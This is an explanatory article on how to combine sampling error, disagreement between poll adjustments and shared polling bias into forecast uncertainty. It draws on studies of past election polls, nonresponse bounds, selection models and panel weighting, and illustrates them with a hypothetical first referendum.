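In the 2026 Texas Senate race, the leads in the final polls by the Times and Siena, AtlasIntel and YouGov differed by only about three points, but all three polls understated the Democrat's lead by at least five points. A forecast range has to allow for both the differences between polls and the error they share.

The gap between a poll's raw and adjusted results measures neither. Using it as an error bar would assign more error to polls whose results changed more when pollsters corrected known imbalances, and no error to a poll whose result stayed the same.

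The gap shows how much the adjustment changed the published figure, and the forecaster can then ask how reliable the targets are. In the invented poll used earlier, weighting to the official result of the last election moved Yes from 51.3% to 48.3%. If age weights had caused that change, there would be little reason to doubt it, because the census counts people by age. But this weighting depends on how respondents recall voting, which is less reliable. If the right correction could be anything from zero to the full three points, with every value equally likely, this step adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.9 points on the share, much less than the gap.

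### Adding up the errors

Statisticians usually combine errors through their variances, the squares of their standard deviations, because the variances of unrelated errors add up. For a poll, a useful approximation is

total variance ≈ sampling variance + variance between adjustments + variance of shared error.

The first two terms come from the law of total variance. If nobody knows which adjustment is right, the variance is the average variance within adjustments plus the variance of the results across them. The size of the third term can't be determined from the interviews alone.

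The Florida experiment of 2016, in which five teams adjusted the same interviews, gives figures for the first two terms. The five leads had a standard deviation of 1.95 points. For 867 respondents, the textbook sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.7 points on a candidate's share, or 3.4 on the lead in a two-way race. (It was slightly lower in Florida, because about a fifth of respondents backed neither main candidate.) Together they give

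√(3.4² + 1.95²) = 3.9 points on the lead.

The adjustments account for a quarter of the combined variance, but for more than half in SurveyMonkey's Alabama poll. The eight leads in that poll had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and its stated margin of error implies a sampling standard deviation of 5.6 points, which gives a combined standard deviation of 8.6 points.

These totals leave out error that all the adjustments share, which can be larger than the differences between them. In 2024, every version of Josh Clinton's reweighted national poll had Harris ahead, but Trump won the popular vote.

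The middle term also depends on which adjustments the forecaster includes. Pollsters choose which variables to use and how to use them, for example whether to match education overall or within each region. Hartman and colleagues warn that this choice leaves "almost unlimited researcher degrees of freedom". The variance looks smaller if the forecaster adds several near-copies of a typical method, and larger if they add an eccentric one.

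Adding variances is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose first-time voters tend not to answer polls and the turnout model also gives them too little weight. Both errors lower the share of the side these voters favor, so the simple sum understates the uncertainty. The sum overstates it when errors tend to offset each other, as when a strict turnout model compensates for a sample with too many voters.

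The terms can also overlap. If a sample happens to contain too many past supporters of one party, past-vote weighting will change its result substantially, while the same weighting might not change another sample's result at all. A forecaster who measures the effect in one poll therefore counts some chance variation twice, once as sampling error and once as disagreement between adjustments. Averaging the effect across several polls reduces this problem.

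### An illustrative referendum

Suppose a poll of about 1,000 people before a first referendum has Yes on 48%, excluding undecided voters. The sampling error in that share has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The forecaster judges that the standard deviation is 2 points for differences between defensible adjustments and 3 points for shared error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the results are as follows.

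| Errors included | Standard deviation of the Yes share | 95% range for the Yes share | Probability that Yes wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.6 | 44.9% to 51.1% | 11% |
| Sampling and adjustments | 2.6 | 43.0% to 53.0% | 22% |
| Sampling, adjustments and shared error | 3.9 | 40.3% to 55.7% | 31% |

Yes wins if the poll has understated its support by more than two points. With sampling error alone, that takes an error of 1.25 standard deviations (2 ÷ 1.6). With all three kinds of error, it takes only about half a standard deviation (2 ÷ 3.9).

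Adding more polls would remove only part of the uncertainty. If ten such polls averaged 48% and their adjustment errors were independent, the first two variances would shrink to a tenth of their size, but Yes would still have a 26% chance of winning. If all ten firms used the same adjustment, its error would not average out, and the chance would be 29%.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the size of the shared error very precisely. Lowering it from 3 points to 2 reduces the chance of a Yes win to 27%, and raising it to 4 increases the chance to 34%. Correlation between the adjustment error and the shared error has a similar effect. The chance is 33% if the correlation is 0.5 and 26% if it is −0.5.

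Expecting the error to go in a particular direction matters more. If the forecaster thinks polls will probably overstate Yes by one point, the forecast moves to 47% and the chance of a Yes win falls to 22%. Expecting them to understate it by one point raises the chance to 40%. Forecasters should therefore have good evidence before they shift the centre of a forecast, especially since the polling error reversed direction between 2024 and 2026.

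### Estimating shared error from past elections

In ordinary elections, forecasters can estimate the error that polls share by comparing past polls with election results. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues modelled each poll in their study of US state elections as a random draw from a normal distribution. The centre of that distribution could differ from the election result, and this difference is the bias common to that election's polls. The variance was the textbook sampling variance plus an additional amount that covers differences between firms, including their adjustments.

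The shared bias on a candidate's share, ignoring its direction, averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. If errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times their average size, which gives 2.6, 2.9 and 1.5 points. The three points in the referendum example are close to the figure for governors. Including the presidential figure in the Florida calculation (1.5 points on the share, or 3 on the lead) raises the total from 3.9 points to 4.9, which still doesn't allow for people changing their minds in the remaining eight weeks.

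Averaging polls cannot remove this bias. Panagopoulos (2021) examined 14 national polls completed in the last week of the 2020 presidential campaign and found that they gave Biden an average lead of 7.6 points, which was 3.1 points too high. If each poll had interviewed 1,000 people, the sampling error of the average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same error twice. The typical error of 3.5 points that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found for single polls already includes sampling error, differences between firms and shared bias, so a forecaster would use it in place of the sum of those three terms. The split between bias and variance also depends on the model. A model that records which firm conducted each poll treats some of the apparent random variation as bias in individual polls, as a post on Statistical Modeling, Causal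 Inference, and Social Science explains.

*Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (Cademartori, 2026) used the law of total variance to find what limited a forecast of Wisconsin's 2016 presidential vote. The forecasting model gave a 95% range of 47.8% to 56.4% for Hillary Clinton's share. Cademartori added 18 hypothetical polls, taken a week before the election, that differed in interview method, target population and adjustment for party. All 18 together would have reduced the forecast's standard deviation by only about a tenth.

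Knowing the exact level of support in every state on the following day would have reduced the forecast's uncertainty by about two thirds. The remaining third came from possible changes of opinion before the vote. Among the model's sources of polling bias, only the error common to a state's polls made a substantial difference. The model's designers had to decide in advance how large such errors were likely to be, so these figures are not independent evidence of the errors' size. They do show that a forecaster who allows for substantial shared error should expect little benefit from more polls of the same kind.

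Past errors are less helpful for predicting which party the polls will overstate. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) found that polls did not systematically favor either party across state contests, but overstated Democratic support by about two points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Errors may also be getting smaller but more uniform. A researcher commenting on the blog post described a newer study that found this trend in 6,375 polls from 318 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022.

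Before a vote without precedent, a forecaster has to decide which past errors are relevant. Final referendum polls missed the share by about three points in Scotland, four in the EU vote, 3.6 in Quebec in 1995 and one or two in Alberta, which also gives a typical error of about three points. But four votes are very few, and three of them are well known partly because the polls were wrong. The polls overstated support for change in Scotland and Quebec but understated it in the EU referendum, so the errors did not consistently favour one side. The figure of three points is a judgement, and a forecaster who expects the new question to bring out unusual voters has reason to choose a larger one.

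### Testing for a missing weighting variable

Forecasters can also ask how wrong the weights would have to be to change the winner. Hartman and Huang (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, imagine ideal weights that include a variable the pollster left out. Each respondent's weight then has an error, which is the difference between the actual weight and the ideal one. The resulting bias is

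bias = ρ × √(V<sub>Y</sub> × V<sub>w</sub> × R² ÷ (1 − R²)).

The pollster can calculate V<sub>Y</sub>, the variance of the answers, and V<sub>w</sub>, the variance of the actual weights. The pollster doesn't know R², the proportion of the variance in the ideal weights that comes from the errors, or ρ, the correlation between the errors and the answers. If either R² or ρ is zero, there is no bias. A missing variable therefore biases the estimate only if, after allowing for the variables already in the weights, the sample is unbalanced on it and it is related to the vote.

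Hartman and Huang summarise the risk in a "robustness value", the level that R² and ρ² would both have to reach to erase the lead. They tested this on two state polls by ABC News and *The Washington Post* from October 2020, using their own weights for age, sex, race, education, party and whether people were born-again Christians.

| | Michigan | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 770 | 619 |
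| Raw Biden lead | +7.25 | +0.65 |
| Weighted Biden lead | +4.57 | −0.37 |
| Robustness value | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Result | +2.78 | −1.35 |

To erase Biden's lead in Michigan, the errors would have to explain 11% of the variation in both the ideal weights and the vote. In North Carolina, where the weights had already changed which candidate was ahead, 1% would be enough to erase Trump's lead.

It is hard to judge whether 11% is a lot, so Hartman and Huang compared it with known variables by removing each from the weights in turn and measuring the effect. Leaving out a variable as important as party would have moved the lead by 1.9 points in Michigan and 1.2 in North Carolina. A missing variable would therefore have to be more than twice as important as party to erase the lead in Michigan, but one less than a third as important could erase it in North Carolina.

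Both weighted polls had the right winner but were too favourable to Biden, by 1.8 and 1.0 points. These errors are close in size to the effect of leaving out a variable like party, although sampling error could easily explain them.

A simpler test works for poll questions that have no population figure to weight to. In the weighted Michigan sample, 67% said they were following the election very closely. Hartman and Huang tried every target for that group from 0% to 100%, and the lead hardly changed. In Wisconsin's 2026 primary, by contrast, Morris's ideology target moved the lead by 11 points. Before a first referendum, pollsters could run this test on national identity or trust in government without knowing the right target for either.

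The comparison with known variables is less reassuring for a new kind of vote. Hartman and Huang acknowledge that a result may look robust only because none of the variables in the weights predicts the vote or response well. In the EU referendum, a pollster who used social grade for the comparison would have underestimated the error from leaving out education, which divided voters far more sharply.

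### Bounds on the people who did not answer

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, start with the people who did not respond. If r is the response rate,

true share = r × share among respondents + (1 − r) × share among nonrespondents.

A poll measures respondents' preferences but provides no direct evidence on nonrespondents' votes. For example, in a national poll by the *Times* and Siena from early summer 2024, the pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate just under 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between Trump and Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. His true share could therefore be anywhere from 0.7%, if no nonrespondent supported him, to 99.4%, if they all did.

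Narrowing these bounds requires an assumption about how nonrespondents would vote. A larger sample with the same response rate would leave the bounds just as wide. Weighting would not narrow them either, because knowing nonrespondents' age or education does not reveal how they would vote.

Dominitz and Manski propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error", the largest typical error (root mean squared error) their assumptions allow. They pair it with an estimate in the middle of the possible range.

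| Assumption about nonrespondents | Estimate of Trump's share | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% support Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| Support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents | 49.5% | 5.1 points |
| Same support as among respondents | 54.4% | 1.3 points |

These margins are not 95% margins. The usual 95% margin in the last row would be 2.5 points.

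The bounds in the first row are too wide to use in a forecast. They would let Trump win less than 1% of the vote, even though polls with response rates of 1% or 2% often come within a few points of the result. Michael Bailey, a political scientist at Georgetown University who is critical of current polling, acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that polls had done fairly well in 2018 and 2022. He explained that polls are always vulnerable to nonresponse bias but do not always have it, and that they can go wrong quickly when it does cause trouble.

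In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which uses election polling as an example of missing data, Dominitz and Manski (2025) reply that past results can justify narrower bounds only if the evidence is good and the election environment is stable. In their paper on polls, they also question the statistical basis for treating past polls as random draws from an imaginary population of polls, as studies like that of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues do.

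The two approaches are easier to reconcile than this exchange suggests, because past errors also imply bounds. If nonresponse were the only source of shared error, an average bias of two points at response rates of 1% or 2% would mean that respondents and nonrespondents typically differed by about two points after weighting. Past errors therefore support something much closer to the table's third row than to its first.

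In the referendum example, with Yes on 48% and a 2% response rate, Yes would win if its support were just over two points higher among nonrespondents than among respondents. The arithmetic is the same for any vote, but in a first referendum there is less evidence about whether such a difference is likely. Dominitz and Manski suggest combining election results with follow-up studies of people who did not respond at first. Until pollsters have such evidence, bounds can show which outcomes are possible under an assumption, but to give a probability, a forecaster must also judge how likely each outcome is.

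### Modelling who responds

Bailey has called for selection models, which estimate response and opinion together, instead of weighting. In the interview, he illustrated the problem with an Iowa poll taken during Barack Obama's campaign against John McCain. The sample had too few young people, so the pollsters gave them more weight, and Obama's support fell even though he was popular with the young. According to Bailey, the pollster Ken Goldstein explained that "the young people we had were weird" because they were unusually conservative.

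Economists, including James Heckman, developed these models in the 1970s. One equation describes each person's willingness to respond, and another describes their support for, say, Yes. Each has a random part for everything that age, education and the other known characteristics don't explain. If the two random parts are uncorrelated, weighting by those characteristics is enough to correct for nonresponse. If people who are more willing to respond are also keener on Yes than their characteristics predict, the correlation is positive and the weighted poll overstates Yes.

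The same correlation causes a larger error when fewer people respond. In an evenly divided electorate with normally distributed random parts, a correlation of 0.02 makes the poll overstate the Yes share by 0.6 points if half of the people respond, and by 1.9 points if 2% do. Bailey compares this to a teacher asking for a volunteer. The only volunteer from a class of 100 is likely to be more unusual than the only volunteer from a class of five.

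To estimate the correlation, pollsters need something that changes who responds without changing how anyone votes. They could offer a larger payment to randomly chosen people. If the extra people who respond are less likely to support Yes, pollsters can use the model to infer that those who still refuse are even less likely to support it. Without such an experiment, the estimate of the correlation depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions.

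Even with an experiment, the evidence would be weak at today's response rates. In the illustration above, raising the response rate from 1% to 2% would lower the measured Yes share by only 0.2 points. A pollster would need hundreds of thousands of interviews to detect that change reliably, even though the poll would still be wrong by about two points. The method is more promising for surveys that can raise their response rates a lot. Dominitz and Manski, who also reject the assumption behind weighting, note that economists came to doubt the strong assumptions that selection models need.

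### When adjustment removes false swings

Adjustments can also make a forecast more certain, because good weights reduce both chance variation and bias. This is especially useful when a forecaster wants to know whether opinion has changed. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out when forecasters compare one poll with an earlier one. But the bias can change from week to week if one side's supporters become less willing to respond.

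Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, studied this with a panel on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. They focused on 83,283 people who first answered before the 3 October debate, in which the Republican, Mitt Romney, did unexpectedly well against Obama. These people answered more than four times on average. The researchers used MRP to adjust the results to the demographics of the 2008 electorate, then repeated the analysis with party affiliation included.

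When the results were adjusted for demographics alone, Obama's share of the two-party vote fell by six points in the four days after the debate, and Romney took the lead. Adjusting for party as well reduced the drop to two or three points and kept Obama ahead throughout. Across the whole period, it reduced the swings by more than half. For two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to respond, which accounted for most of the apparent change. Most of the people Romney did gain had previously been undecided.

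Xbox users were not typical voters, but the demographically adjusted results followed ordinary telephone polls closely, and the researchers report finding the same kind of nonresponse in standard polls. They weighted by the party affiliation each person gave at their first interview, before the debate, so that later changes of party could not distort the weights. A target that moves with the sample can have the opposite fault and hide a real change, as Opinium's attitude weights partly did in May 2016.

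A pollster can use the same approach before the first referendum on a question. The pollster records people's party or referendum preference at the start of the campaign, interviews them again later and weights those who return to match the original group. Any bias in the original panel would remain, but a temporary drop in one side's willingness to respond would be much less likely to look like a change of opinion.
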